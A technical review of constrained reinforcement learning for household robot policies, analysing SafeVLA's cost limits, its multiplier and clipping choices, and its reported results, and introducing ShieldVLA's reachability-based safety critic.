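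The revised version also adds up all $K$ kinds of cost at each step, and its losses and multiplier update still contain one $\lambda$ and one $b$. The code very probably works the same way, since Zhang and colleagues' training command takes only one cost limit. The revised version also lists OmniSafe in its training software, and OmniSafe's Lagrangian version of PPO keeps one multiplier and updates it from one average cost.

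Two hypothetical policies for finding an object show why this matters. Suppose the separate limits are 2.4 for damage to the robot and 0.068 for damage to objects, each 20% of the cost that Zhang and colleagues measured for FLaRe. The limit on the sum is 2.32, as in SafeVLA.

| | Careful near shelves | Careful near walls |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 84% | 86% |
| Robot cost | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Object cost | 0.05 | 0.40 |
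| Sum | 2.05 | 2.00 |
| Meets the limit on the sum | Yes | Yes |
| Meets both separate limits | Yes | No |

With a limit on the sum, training should prefer the policy that is careful near walls, since it has a higher success rate and a slightly lower sum. But its object cost is eight times the other policy's. That cost is also higher than the 0.34 of FLaRe, which had no safety training, even though the sum falls from 12.34 to 2.00.

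The single multiplier can't correct this, because it falls whenever the sum is below 2.32. With separate limits, the object multiplier would rise by about 0.012 per update until the robot became more careful near shelves, no matter how rarely it hit walls.

Random variation makes the problem worse. If the robot cost varied between episodes with a standard deviation of 10, the average over 32 episodes would typically be off by about 1.8. An increase of 0.35 in the object cost would be too small to detect in the sum of the two costs.

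Scaling the costs before adding them would help only partly. Dividing each cost by its limit would give the two costs equal importance, and the sum would then have a limit of 2. But a robot that did no damage to itself could still cause twice the permitted damage to objects.

In Zhang and colleagues' results, a falling total may have hidden a rise in one cost. After constrained training, the average cost for disturbing dangerous equipment was 0.065, compared with 0.020 for FLaRe, while the total fell from 12.01 to 1.77. If both averages come from 200 test episodes, they amount to 13 and 4 cost points, and a single long contact could account for the difference. The other costs that mainly concern objects fell, so the summed limit reduced most kinds of harm here, but it didn't guarantee that result.

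### Clipping in the wrong direction

Another weakness of SafeVLA's printed formula is that it uses PPO's minimum for both the reward and the cost. The minimum is cautious for a reward, which training should increase, because it limits how much changing an action's probability can improve the objective, but not how much it can worsen it. Training should decrease a cost, so the cautious choice for it would be a maximum.

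Suppose the old policy turned towards a crowded shelf with probability 0.20. Turning saves time, so its reward advantage is 0.2, but it often knocks something over, so its cost advantage is 1. While PPO reuses the same batch of experience, updates driven by other situations raise the probability to 0.26. The ratio of the new probability to the old is now 1.3, above the upper clip limit of 1.1.

In the printed cost loss, the minimum of $1.3 \times 1$ and $1.1 \times 1$ is 1.1. A slight change in the probability doesn't change this number, so the loss has no gradient and doesn't make the turn less likely. The reward loss has no gradient for the same reason.

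If training combines the advantages first, a multiplier of 0.5 gives $(0.2 - 0.5 \times 1)/1.5 = -0.2$. The minimum of $1.3 \times (-0.2)$ and $1.1 \times (-0.2)$ is $-0.26$, the unclipped term, so the gradient is not zero and the update makes the turn less likely.

The table gives the slope of the training objective at three ratios. A negative slope means that the update lowers the action's probability.

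| Ratio | Two separately clipped losses | One clipped loss with the combined advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 1.0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1.3 | 0 | −0.2 |

The separately clipped losses stop correcting the dangerous turn when it has become too likely. They also keep lowering its probability after it has dropped below the clip range, where PPO would normally stop. Using a maximum in the cost loss would fix both problems.

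The effect on training is probably modest. Zhang and colleagues used each batch for only four rounds of updates, and every new batch resets the ratio to 1, where the two versions have the same gradient. The software may not contain the mistake, because OmniSafe combines the advantages before clipping. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) gives the loss in this form, without the division by $1+\lambda$. Anyone who implements SafeVLA from the paper should also combine the advantages before clipping.

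### What separate multipliers require

Using separate multipliers requires estimating which cost an action is likely to increase. This takes either two cost critics, one for objects and one for the robot, or one network with two outputs, like the one Kim, Oh and colleagues used for their walking robots. Either is a small addition to a large VLA.

At least one policy must also be able to meet both limits. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) states the usual assumption, Slater's condition, that some policy stays below every limit by some margin. If one policy meets the object limit and another meets the robot limit, but none meets both, at least one multiplier keeps rising until the reward no longer influences the policy.

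Slater's condition is easy to satisfy for a household robot, since a robot that stands still in a safe place has zero costs, which are below any positive limits. But the robot may not be able to do anything useful within those limits. If the only way to the kitchen is a narrow corridor lined with vases, it might have to either brush the wall or knock over a vase, and strict limits on both kinds of damage could reduce its success rate to almost 0. If a limit is exactly 0, the cost can't go below it, so the multiplier never falls, and it rises after every batch that contains any harm.

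FLaRe's robot cost of 12.0 exceeds its limit of 2.4 by 9.6, while its object cost of 0.34 exceeds its limit of 0.068 by only 0.27. With the same learning rate, the robot multiplier would initially rise about 35 times as fast as the object multiplier. Dividing each excess by its limit removes this difference, because both costs start at five times their limits. It doesn't provide more data about rare harm, though, which is the hardest requirement to meet. At the object limit, 32 episodes contain a total object cost of only about two, which gives a critic very little to learn from. Adding more crowded rooms to training could provide more examples, but the average cost would then no longer describe an ordinary home.

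*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) compares separate and summed costs. In its CarGoal2 task, a simulated car drives to a series of goals and has costs for entering hazardous areas, touching vases and setting vases in motion. The usual version of the benchmark adds these costs together. With one critic and one multiplier per cost, and all three limits relaxed, the car's return was 14.15 and its total cost was 12.45. With a summed cost, its return was 12.5 and its total cost was 17.2.

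This result is encouraging for separate costs because the car earned more reward and did less harm, but it comes from one selected setting in one task, and none of the three costs measures damage to the car. The separate limits mostly worked as intended. Relaxing only the hazard limit raised the hazard cost from 2.66 to 5.89, and relaxing only the limit on moving vases raised the cost of moving them from 1.67 to 5.16. Relaxing the limit on touching vases barely changed its cost, because contact was rare.

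### Other ways to enforce a limit

The main weakness of the basic Lagrangian method is that its multipliers respond slowly. Constrained policy optimisation, PID control and barrier penalties each address this differently, and all three can keep the costs of object damage and robot damage separate.

#### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), from the 2017 paper that also set out the general form of the problem, solves a small constrained problem at every update. It looks for the new policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward advantage that satisfies

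$$J_{c_i}(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_{c_i}\right] \le b_i$$

for every cost. The first term is the current policy's discounted cost, and the second predicts how much the update will change it. The expectation uses states that the old policy $\pi_k$ visited and actions that the new policy would choose there. A further condition keeps the new policy close to the old one, so that the prediction stays reasonably accurate.

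Suppose the object cost is 0.05 below its limit and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The average cost advantage can then be at most $0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005$ per step. If the object cost is 0.05 above the limit, the average must be $-0.0005$ or lower, so the update has to reduce damage to objects.

CPO calculates new multipliers for each update, so they don't lag behind the policy. But its approximations can be wrong, and it requires the curvature of the policy's behavior, which takes a lot of computation for a network as large as a VLA. It also did worse than adjustable multipliers in the hand-touching task from *ContactRL* described earlier.

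#### PID control

A PID controller sets a multiplier using the current excess (the proportional part), the sum of past excesses (the integral part) and the latest change in cost (the derivative part). With $e_k = J_k - b$, one common form is

$$\lambda_k = \max\left(0,\ K_P e_k + K_I \sum_{j \le k} e_j + K_D \max(J_k - J_{k-1}, 0)\right).$$

The basic multiplier update has only the integral part. Adding a proportional part with $K_P = 0.05$ to the four updates above changes the multipliers from 0.351, 0.526, 0.561 and 0.526 to 0.851, 0.776, 0.611 and 0.476. The multiplier is now highest when the cost is highest, and it falls as soon as the cost does. The derivative part is 0 here because the cost never rises.

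In SafeVLA, Zhang and colleagues tried PID control and an augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a further penalty that grows faster than the excess over the cost limit. Each table entry gives the success rate, then the average total cost.

| Method | Finding an object | Picking up | Fetching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic multiplier | 86.5%, 1.85 | 92.8%, 0.37 | 63.7%, 8.08 |
| PID control | 85.9%, 1.64 | 86.2%, 2.27 | 63.5%, 8.29 |
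| Augmented Lagrangian | 84.9%, 3.33 | 92.8%, 1.65 | 67.3%, 7.99 |

PID control had a slightly lower cost than the basic multiplier for finding objects, but it did clearly worse at picking them up. The augmented method did best at fetching, but its cost of 3.33 for finding objects exceeded the limit of 2.32 used in training. Two of the three tasks had fewer than 200 test episodes, so many of these differences could be due to chance. These results give little reason to prefer the more complicated methods, although we can't tell from the final costs whether PID control reduced swings during training, which is its main purpose.

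#### Barrier penalties

A barrier penalty begins before a policy reaches its limit and grows as it gets closer. The logarithmic barrier that Kim, Oh and colleagues used is undefined once a policy exceeds the limit. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, avoid this by replacing the last part of the curve with a straight line. If $g$ is the cost minus its limit, the penalty is

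$$\phi_\tau(g) = \begin{cases} -\frac{1}{\tau}\log(-g) & \text{if } g \le -\frac{1}{\tau^2} \\ \tau g - \frac{1}{\tau}\log\frac{1}{\tau^2} + \frac{1}{\tau} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The slope of this curve acts as a multiplier. With $\tau = 10$, the slope is 0.1 when the cost is 1 below the limit, 1 when the cost is 0.1 below, and 10 when the cost is 0.01 below. The slope then stays at 10, however far the cost rises above the limit. A policy over its limit therefore incurs a penalty with fixed weight $\tau$, and may stay over the limit if the extra reward outweighs the penalty. Kim, Oh and colleagues' method does not cap the slope, but it has to adjust the limits during training.

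A Lagrangian method can still penalize a policy that meets its limit, because a multiplier that has risen takes time to fall. In the four-update example, the multiplier is still 0.526 after the cost has dropped below the limit. Yang and colleagues' argument that the method has no penalty while a policy meets its limit is therefore too strong, but it applies to a policy that approaches its limit for the first time, when the multiplier may still be close to 0.

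They trained simulated walking robots under a speed limit, using six random seeds. The table compares their method with TRPO-Lagrangian and with an earlier barrier method, interior-point policy optimisation. Each entry gives the average return, then the average cost.

| Robot and cost limit | Earlier barrier method | Lagrangian method | Yang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 250 | 1096, 247 | 1307, 259 | 1342, 239 |
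| Walker, 333 | 3138, 344 | 2785, 295 | 3572, 313 |
| Ant, 465 | 3966, 505 | 3444, 467 | 3752, 449 |
| HalfCheetah, 450 | 3835, 476 | 3303, 515 | 3747, 432 |

Of these three methods, only Yang and colleagues' kept its average cost below the limit for all four robots. Another method in their comparison, which uses adaptive penalties, also did so but earned lower returns. Yang and colleagues' method was much more consistent than the Lagrangian one. For HalfCheetah, the 95% confidence interval for its cost was 432 ± 16, compared with 515 ± 294 for the Lagrangian method.

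Some of the improvement may come from the bonus the method gives the policy for exploring near its limits, rather than from the new barrier. The gap between the earlier barrier method and the new one shows that a barrier alone doesn't ensure compliance. These robots also learned from scratch with small networks and a single cost, and the method, like CPO, needs curvature information that takes a lot of computation. For a VLA with separate object and robot costs, two ordinary multipliers with PPO are probably the better starting point. PID control could be added with little extra computation if the costs swing too much.

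## What constrained fine-tuning achieved on household tasks

SafeVLA's constrained training, which set a single limit on the sum of the two costs, cut the recorded harm in simulation by more than four fifths without lowering the success rate. Robot cost accounted for more than nine tenths of the reduction. Object cost also fell, but less reliably, and the published figures for one task are inconsistent with each other.

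Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned SPOC for each task on eight H100 GPUs. Training took 15 million simulation steps each for finding an object and picking one up, and 25 million for fetching. At 4,096 steps per update, that is about 3,700 updates for each of the simpler tasks and 6,100 for fetching. They ran 543 test episodes in unfamiliar houses.

The most useful comparison is with FLaRe, which started from the same imitation policy and trained for at least as many steps, but on the task reward alone. A variant of FLaRe subtracted a fixed penalty of 1 from the reward for each point of cost. The last policy listed for each task is SPOC before any fine-tuning.

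| Task | Policy | Success rate | Robot cost | Object cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an object | SafeVLA | 86.5% | 1.698 | 0.156 |
| | FLaRe | 82.2% | 12.021 | 0.335 |
| | FLaRe with fixed penalty | 75.0% | 4.42 | 0.335 |
| | SPOC | 43.0% | 13.199 | 0.305 |
| Picking up | SafeVLA | 92.8% | 0.246 | 0.126 |
| | FLaRe | 91.2% | 5.526 | 1.55 |
| | FLaRe with fixed penalty | 91.8% | 7.216 | 0.28 |
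| | SPOC | 86.0% | 7.678 | 2.61 |
| Fetching | SafeVLA | 63.7% | 7.93 | 0.154 |
| | FLaRe | 60.5% | 41.407 | 1.957 |
| | FLaRe with fixed penalty | 45.0% | 16.16 | 2.03 |
| | SPOC | 14.0% | 10.68 | 3.29 |

SafeVLA has the highest success rate and the lowest costs on every task. The drop in robot cost is far too large to be due to chance. The gain in success is much less certain, because SafeVLA completed about 17 more of the 543 test episodes than FLaRe, and two equally good policies would differ by at least that much about one time in five.

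The gain also depends on which test of FLaRe is used. In tests by Hu and colleagues, FLaRe averaged 81.2% success on the same three tasks, against 81.0% for SafeVLA, and was ahead at fetching. The safer conclusion is that the cost limit reduced success little or not at all. That is still a good result, since a robot can easily avoid damage by doing less.

For finding objects, the improvement in object cost is also less impressive when compared with some of the other policies. Over 200 episodes, FLaRe's average object cost of 0.335 adds up to about 67 points, and SafeVLA's 0.156 to about 31. A version of SPOC with a different image encoder averaged 0.191, or about 38 points, without any safety training. However, it found the object in only 58.4% of episodes and had a robot cost of 14.4, so it was a worse policy overall. Poliformer, a navigation policy trained from scratch by reinforcement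 learning, had a robot cost of 6.6, about half of FLaRe's, but its object cost of 2.618 was nearly eight times FLaRe's.

### The fixed penalty's uneven effect

The fixed penalty gave both costs the same weight, but its effect on each varied by task. For finding objects, it cut robot cost by 63% and left object cost unchanged at 0.335. For picking up, it cut object cost by 82%, but robot cost rose by 31%. For fetching, robot cost fell by 61% and object cost rose slightly. The tables don't report the spread between training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but the penalty didn't reliably reduce both kinds of harm.

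The policy trained with a penalty in the SafeVLA comparison may have fetched poorly because the penalty apparently applied from the start, when the policy completed only 14% of its fetches. Most early episodes would then have brought penalties and no reward. Hu and colleagues added their penalty to a policy that could already fetch, and it barely affected success. Training on the reward first and adding the penalty later would have been a stronger baseline.

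Zhang and colleagues compared the adjustable multiplier with fixed penalties weighted at 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. A weight of 1 left the cost at about twice the limit, so the weights most likely to meet the limit without giving up much success are between 1 and 10, a range they didn't test. A finer search might have narrowed the multiplier's lead.

### Separate limits of 20%

Comparing each of SafeVLA's costs with the same cost for FLaRe in the tests shows whether SafeVLA would have met two separate limits of 20%. Fetching appears twice in this table because the first version of the paper gives two different object costs for the same policy.

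| Task | Robot cost as share of FLaRe's | Object cost as share of FLaRe's | Within 20% on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an object | 14% | 47% | No |
| Picking up | 4% | 8% | Yes |
| Fetching, with an object cost of 0.154 | 19% | 8% | Yes |
| Fetching, with an object cost of 1.054 | 19% | 54% | No |

The main results list the object cost for fetching under normal conditions as 0.154, but a table of tests with altered colors, lighting and materials lists it as 1.054. The larger number is probably right. Under the four altered conditions, the object cost was between 0.837 and 1.167. If the normal value were 0.154, even a change of lighting would have multiplied the object cost by seven while slightly reducing the robot cost. A normal value of 1.054 would mean that changes in appearance had little effect on object cost, which is much more plausible.

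SafeVLA probably exceeded a 20% object limit on two of the three tasks, while keeping robot cost under the robot limit on all three. The training had no separate object limit, so exceeding one isn't a failure of the optimization.

SafeVLA does better in the revised paper's breakdown by category. On the object-finding task, its combined cost for fragile collections and critical points was 0.08, or 17% of FLaRe's 0.47. If dangerous equipment also counts as harm to objects, SafeVLA's cost was 0.145, or 30% of FLaRe's 0.49. Whether the policy would have met a limit on harm to objects therefore depends on which events count toward it.

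Blind-spot collisions now make up most of the total. They fell by only 71%, from 3.73 to 1.09, while collisions in corners fell by 93%, from 7.79 to 0.535. A likely reason is that a robot can often avoid a corner using what its cameras currently show, but to avoid a table behind it, it has to remember where the table was.

### Looser and stricter limits

For the object-finding task, Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with limits of 10% and 50% of FLaRe's cost. The numerical limits in this table are based on the revised paper's baseline of 11.5982.

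| Limit | Success rate | Robot cost | Object cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (1.16) | 82.2% | 0.964 | 0.198 | 1.162 |
| 20% (2.32) | 86.5% | 1.698 | 0.156 | 1.854 |
| 50% (5.80) | 86.8% | 5.5 | 0.409 | 5.909 |

The first version used a baseline of 12.356, which gives limits of 1.24, 2.47 and 6.18, and all three policies met them. Under the later baseline, the policies with the strictest and loosest limits exceeded their limits by 0.002 and 0.11. Neither excess matters much, because the limits apply to training houses and these totals come from unfamiliar ones.

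Robot cost followed the limit closely, but object cost rose when the limit tightened from 20% to 10%, and under the 50% limit it was higher than FLaRe's 0.335. Over 200 episodes, object cost totaled roughly 40 points under the 10% limit, 31 under the 20% limit and 82 under the 50% limit, so a handful of bad episodes could explain the reversals. Pushing one stool across a room might add dozens of points. Still, nothing in these results suggests that a developer could control harm to objects by adjusting the summed limit.

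The 10% policy had the same success rate as FLaRe and less than a tenth of its total cost. If strict limits reduce success on this task, the drop seems to be a few percentage points.

### The worst episodes

FLaRe's worst test episode had a cost of 358, compared with 10 for SafeVLA. Even when FLaRe completed the task, the cost was as high as 326.

Such episodes strongly affect the averages. If the worst one came from the object-finding test, it alone accounted for about a seventh of FLaRe's total cost on that test.

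In the revised paper, Zhang and colleagues say this comparison covers all test trajectories, but it probably covers only object finding. SafeVLA's average cost for fetching was at least 8.08. If no fetch episode had a cost above 10, well over half would need a cost of at least 5, which would be a strange distribution for accidents. The accompanying correlation figures discussed below also imply about 189 episodes, more than either of the other two tests contains.

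The claim of no high-cost episodes doesn't extend to fetching in rooms with altered colors. SafeVLA's average cost there was 15.3, so some episodes must have cost more than 10.

None of the 189 object-finding episodes were high-cost. This is good evidence that such episodes are rare, but it is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, a robot running ten errands a day would have a high-cost episode about once a week.

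### Cost and task failure

A robot stuck behind a door fails its task and collects costs, so failure and high cost often go together. Zhang and colleagues measured this link with the correlation coefficient between success and cost, which is 0 if the two have no linear relationship and −1 if they have a perfect negative one.

| Policy | Correlation between success and cost | p-value |
|---|---|---|
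| FLaRe | −0.3946 | 0.00000002 |
| SafeVLA | −0.1793 | 0.01357 |

SafeVLA uses a significance threshold of 1%. Because its p-value of 0.014 is above that threshold, the paper concludes that the trained policy's cost is independent of success and that training decoupled safety from task performance. This doesn't follow, because a p-value of 0.014 is fairly strong evidence of a link. If there were no correlation, a sample would show one at least this strong only 1.4% of the time. The 1% threshold is unusually strict, and under the common threshold of 5% the same test would have rejected independence.

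With about 189 episodes, the 95% confidence interval for SafeVLA's correlation runs from −0.31 to −0.04, which excludes zero but includes values not far from FLaRe's. Treating the two sets of episodes as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between the two correlations. This is above the 1% threshold, so the data don't establish that the policies differ in this respect, though they probably do.

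Zhang and colleagues ran a better test of safe failure in the revised paper, giving the policies unfamiliar goals and instructions that made success almost impossible.

| Policy | Success rate | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 9% | 2.20 |
| FLaRe | 5% | 71.68 |
| SPOC | 6% | 14.63 |

SafeVLA's cost was close to its normal level, and for finding objects it was within the training limit. FLaRe's cost on that task was nearly six times its normal level. FLaRe was also much worse than the imitation policy it came from, a side effect of training on success alone. Such training teaches a robot to keep trying but gives it no reason to avoid contact, so it can do a lot of damage while looking for an object it will never find.

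These averages don't distinguish careful movement from giving up early. On their project page, Zhang and colleagues say SafeVLA is more likely to try another route cautiously or to end a hopeless attempt. Both are sensible, but ending an attempt early would lower the cost even if the robot moved as carelessly as before, because it would have less time to hit things. Reporting the cost per step would help separate the two explanations.

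### Changed appearances and instructions

Zhang and colleagues altered the simulated houses to test whether low costs depend on familiar-looking rooms. One change recolored floors, walls, doors, windows and ceilings. Another varied the hue of the lighting and its brightness, from half to one and a half times normal. A third replaced the materials of objects and furniture. These are SafeVLA's results for finding objects.

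| Condition | Success rate | Robot cost | Object cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.5% | 1.698 | 0.156 |
| Colors | 80.4% | 2.864 | 0.231 |
| Lighting | 83.3% | 2.172 | 0.318 |
| Materials | 83.9% | 2.798 | 0.185 |
| All three | 81.7% | 2.923 | 0.289 |

The total cost exceeded the training limit of 2.32 in all four altered conditions, but was never more than 26% of FLaRe's cost in normal rooms. The table has no results for FLaRe under the same changes, so it can't show whether constrained training made the policy more robust or just gave it a lower cost to start with.

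Changing the lighting raised robot cost by 28% but doubled object cost, which nearly reached FLaRe's normal level. The revised paper reports only the total, which rose from 1.85 to 2.49, so readers cannot see that object cost rose much more.

The first version contains another mistake in the picking-up results. It compares the altered conditions with a normal total cost of 1.196, while the main results give 0.372. With the higher figure, changing a room's appearance seemed to make the robot safer, lowering the cost by 0.31 on average. The revised paper uses 0.372, so the average change becomes an increase of 0.515, which more than doubles the cost. For fetching, new colors raised robot cost from 7.93 to 14.5, while new lighting or materials reduced it slightly.

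Unfamiliar wording caused larger drops in success. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the object-finding task, along with flipped and noisy camera images.

| Change | Success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 1.854 |
| Synonyms | 74.9% | 2.510 |
| Different sentence structure | 82.9% | 3.960 |
| Garbled text | 29.6% | 2.547 |
| Changed order | 19.5% | 1.285 |
| Flipped images | 62.8% | 3.540 |
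| Noisy images | 82.0% | 2.640 |

The direct comparison on synonyms strongly favors SafeVLA, whose cost rose by only 0.66. FLaRe's cost rose from 12.4 to 41.5, and its success rate fell from 82.2% to 57.0%. SafeVLA's cost still exceeded the training limit under five of the six changes.

### Different houses, buildings and policies

The choice of training houses mattered almost as much as the constraint. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the object-finding experiment with simplified one-room scenes that lacked hazards such as tight corners, the policy had a total cost of 5.01 and a success rate of 64.5% in the normal tests, both worse than FLaRe with a fixed penalty. Without those hazards in training, the policy could easily stay under the cost limit without learning to avoid the accidents they cause.

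The one-room scenes changed the hazards, but they also gave the robot no practice in moving between rooms, which probably explains much of the lower success rate. The rise in cost is harder to attribute to navigation alone.

SafeVLA's costs stayed low in buildings unlike the houses it was trained in. In DivScene, which has 81 types of scene, including stores, workplaces and hospitals, its average cost was 1.0, compared with 10.5 for FLaRe and 14.4 for SPOC. SafeVLA found the object in 39% of attempts, and FLaRe in 37%. Costs were highest in stores, at 2.3 for SafeVLA and 15.1 for FLaRe.

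The method also worked on policies other than SPOC. Zhang and colleagues applied it to EmbCLIP, Embodied-Codebook and a version of each with another image encoder. On Safety-CHORES, total costs started between 25.8 and 39.6 and fell by more than 90% for all four policies. On three older benchmarks, they fell by 67 to 85%. Success rates rose or fell by less than seven percentage points. These results are some of the best evidence in the paper because they make it unlikely that the main result was a lucky run with one policy.

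Another generalization test used five extra categories of unsafe behavior from GPT-4, but these overlap so heavily with the original five that the test mostly counted the same events again under new names. SafeVLA's low costs in all five new categories are therefore weaker evidence of generalization than they seem. FLaRe's printed total of 11.14 also doesn't match the sum of its five parts, which is 8.15. SafeVLA's total of 0.53 is much lower than either number.

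One of those extra categories, fallen objects, is still informative because a fall is closer to breakage than movement alone is. Its cost was 0.679 for FLaRe and 0.185 for SafeVLA, a 73% reduction.

### The headline figures

In the abstract of the published paper, Zhang and colleagues report an 83.58% reduction in cost compared with FLaRe and a 3.85% increase in success. They do not explain there how they calculated either number, but both can be reconstructed from the main results.

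The reductions in total cost were 85.0% for finding objects, 94.7% for picking up and 81.4% for fetching, which average 87.0%. The published figure comes from adding the costs across tasks before comparing them:

$$1 - \frac{1.854 + 0.372 + 8.084}{12.356 + 7.076 + 43.364} = 1 - \frac{10.310}{62.796} = 83.58\%.$$

Fetching accounts for 69% of FLaRe's combined cost, so it largely determines the overall reduction. If the higher object cost for fetching is correct, that reduction is 82.1%. The error has little effect on the overall figure because object cost is a small part of the combined cost. It has a larger effect on the reduction in object cost, which, calculated the same way, is 89% with the lower value and 65% with the higher one. The reduction in robot cost is 83% in either case.

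The success figure is a relative increase. SafeVLA's mean success rate was 81.0% and FLaRe's was 78.0%, a difference of 3 percentage points, or 3.85% of FLaRe's rate. Averaging the three tasks' relative increases gives 4.1% instead.

These discrepancies hardly affect the case for constrained training, but the revision made them harder to notice by reporting only total costs. It still gives a cost of 8.084 for fetching in one table and 8.984 for the same policy in another. The 0.9 difference is the earlier discrepancy in object cost, which readers can't identify from the revised paper alone. The missing breakdown affects more than this paper, because other groups, including Tayal and Nambi (2026) in *ShieldVLA*, now measure their methods against SafeVLA.

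Zhang and colleagues also break down costs by room, and report lower costs for SafeVLA than for FLaRe in living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and bathrooms on every task. But FLaRe's four room costs for picking up add up to only 2.25, compared with 7.08 in the main results. Based on the room figures, the reduction for picking up would be 68% instead of 95%, so the size of the gain on this task is less certain than it appears from the main table.

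### Real robots

In March 2025, Zhang and colleagues had not yet tested SafeVLA on a physical robot. Their revised paper includes a real-robot trial of picking up objects but reports no success rate or cost for it. The paper still lists reliance on simulation as a main limitation.

FLaRe's results suggest that the task skills will transfer to real robots. After fine-tuning in the same simulator, it succeeded in 80.7% of its real-world trials, according to Hu and colleagues. Low costs may transfer less well because they depend on clearances of a few centimeters, and a real base that slips or overshoots can hit a door frame that the simulated one would miss. The first version of *SafeVLA* recommends physical barriers or a filter on the robot's actions as additional protection.

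## Correcting the policy only in unsafe states

A Lagrange multiplier gives cost the same weight in every state, whether the robot is crossing an empty hall or squeezing past a shelf of glasses. Tayal and Nambi argue that this makes a policy too cautious where there is no danger, and that a limit on average cost still allows serious accidents in individual episodes. Their method, ShieldVLA (September 2026), trains the policy only on reward in safe states and switches to training only on safety in unsafe ones.

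The complaint about timidity is only partly right. In an empty hall, no move should change the expected damage, so every move has a cost advantage of 0 and the multiplier only scales down the reward advantage. With a multiplier of 0.5, a useful left turn with a reward advantage of 0.12 has a combined advantage of 0.12/1.5 = 0.08, so training still makes the turn more likely. Estimation errors can reverse this. If the robot happens to hit a kitchen table some time after the turn, the turn may wrongly get an estimated cost advantage of 0.3. The combined advantage is then (0.12 − 0.5 × 0.3)/1.5 = −0.02, so the update makes a good move less likely. Such errors mostly cancel over many episodes, but they slow training.

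The objection to limiting average cost is stronger, because a policy that jams its arm against a door frame in one episode out of 100 can still meet the limit.

### The worst future margin

ShieldVLA starts from a signed safety margin $\ell(s)$, which is zero or positive in a safe state and negative during a violation. In its simplest test environment, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a required clearance of 0.3. A robot 0.5 from the obstacle has a margin of 0.2, and a robot 0.2 away has a margin of −0.1.

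The safety value of a state is the lowest margin the robot will meet from then on if it acts as safely as possible:

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t).$$

If the value is negative, every way of continuing leads to a violation. The idea comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a part of control theory that works out from which states a system can stay safe. The classical calculation needs the equations of motion and a grid over all states, which rules it out for camera images. ShieldVLA instead trains a critic $Q(s,a)$ to estimate the safety value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as safely as possible afterwards:

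$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]\right\}.$$

The minimum is the worse of the present margin and the best value available in the next state $s'$, whereas an ordinary cost critic would add the two.

### A vase in three states

Suppose the robot stands next to an upright vase, and the margin is 1. The robot can wait, which changes nothing, or push the vase past its balance point. After a push, the margin is still positive, at 0.2, because the leaning vase has not hit anything yet, but the robot can no longer stop the fall. Once the vase has fallen, the margin is −1 and stays there.

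We compute the worst margin ahead by working backwards. It is −1 for the fallen vase, min(0.2, −1) = −1 for the leaning vase, and min(1, −1) = −1 for pushing. Waiting keeps it at 1. The leaning vase's current margin is positive but its worst margin ahead is negative, so the critic can flag the danger before any cost occurs.

Training can't set $\gamma$ to 1, however. Waiting in the upright state leads back to the same state, so the update requires only that $V = \min(1, V)$, which every value from −1 to 1 satisfies. An estimate that started at 0 would stay there. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the remedy, a discount below 1, to Fisac and colleagues (2019). With $\gamma = 0.99$, the condition becomes $V = 0.01 + 0.99V$, and the only solution is 1.

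| | Margin now | Worst margin ahead | Value at $\gamma = 0.99$ | Value at $\gamma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase has fallen | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Vase is leaning | 0.2 | −1 | −0.988 | −0.4 |
| Vase is upright, robot pushes | 1 | −1 | −0.968 | 0.3 |
| Vase is upright, robot waits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the critic rates pushing the vase as safe. A higher discount factor lets the critic account for later accidents, but only up to a limit. If the margin is 1 until an unavoidable accident takes it to −1, a critic with $\gamma$ at 0.99 gives a positive value to any state at least 69 steps before the accident. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, which Tayal and Nambi used for one of their robots, the threshold is 14 steps, or 1.4 seconds.

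The critic also learns slowly, because each update passes information about an accident back by only one step. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by taking the worst margin over a randomly chosen number of recorded steps.

The training target printed in *ShieldVLA* is wrong for the final state of an episode. The target should be that state's own margin, but the formula multiplies the margin by $1-\gamma$. If the fall ended the episode, the fallen vase would count as −0.01 instead of −1, and pushing would have a slightly positive value of 0.002. The software may well compute the target correctly. If it doesn't, the error matters most in the arm task, where contact with the obstacle ends the episode.

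### The gate

For each camera image $o$, ShieldVLA takes the policy's average action $\bar a$ and checks whether its safety value exceeds a small threshold $\delta$. The answer selects the loss that training reduces:

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} & \text{if } Q(o, \bar a) > \delta \\ -\beta\, Q(o, \bar a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When an action's safety value is above the threshold, the policy gets an ordinary PPO update on the task reward. Below the threshold, the update doesn't use the reward and shifts the action in whatever direction raises its safety value. For example, a policy that would push the vase learns to push less, while one that would wait next to it learns from the reward. These formulas suit continuous movements, but SPOC's 20 fixed moves can't be averaged. The natural substitute would be the mean safety value of the moves, weighted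 by the probability of each.

The method still contains a multiplier, the weight $\beta$, which follows the average cost in the same way as SafeVLA's multiplier but acts only where the gate has detected danger. $\beta$ stays between 0.5 and 15. For the household tasks, the cost limits are 2.32 and 8.67, which are 20% of FLaRe's cost, as in SafeVLA.

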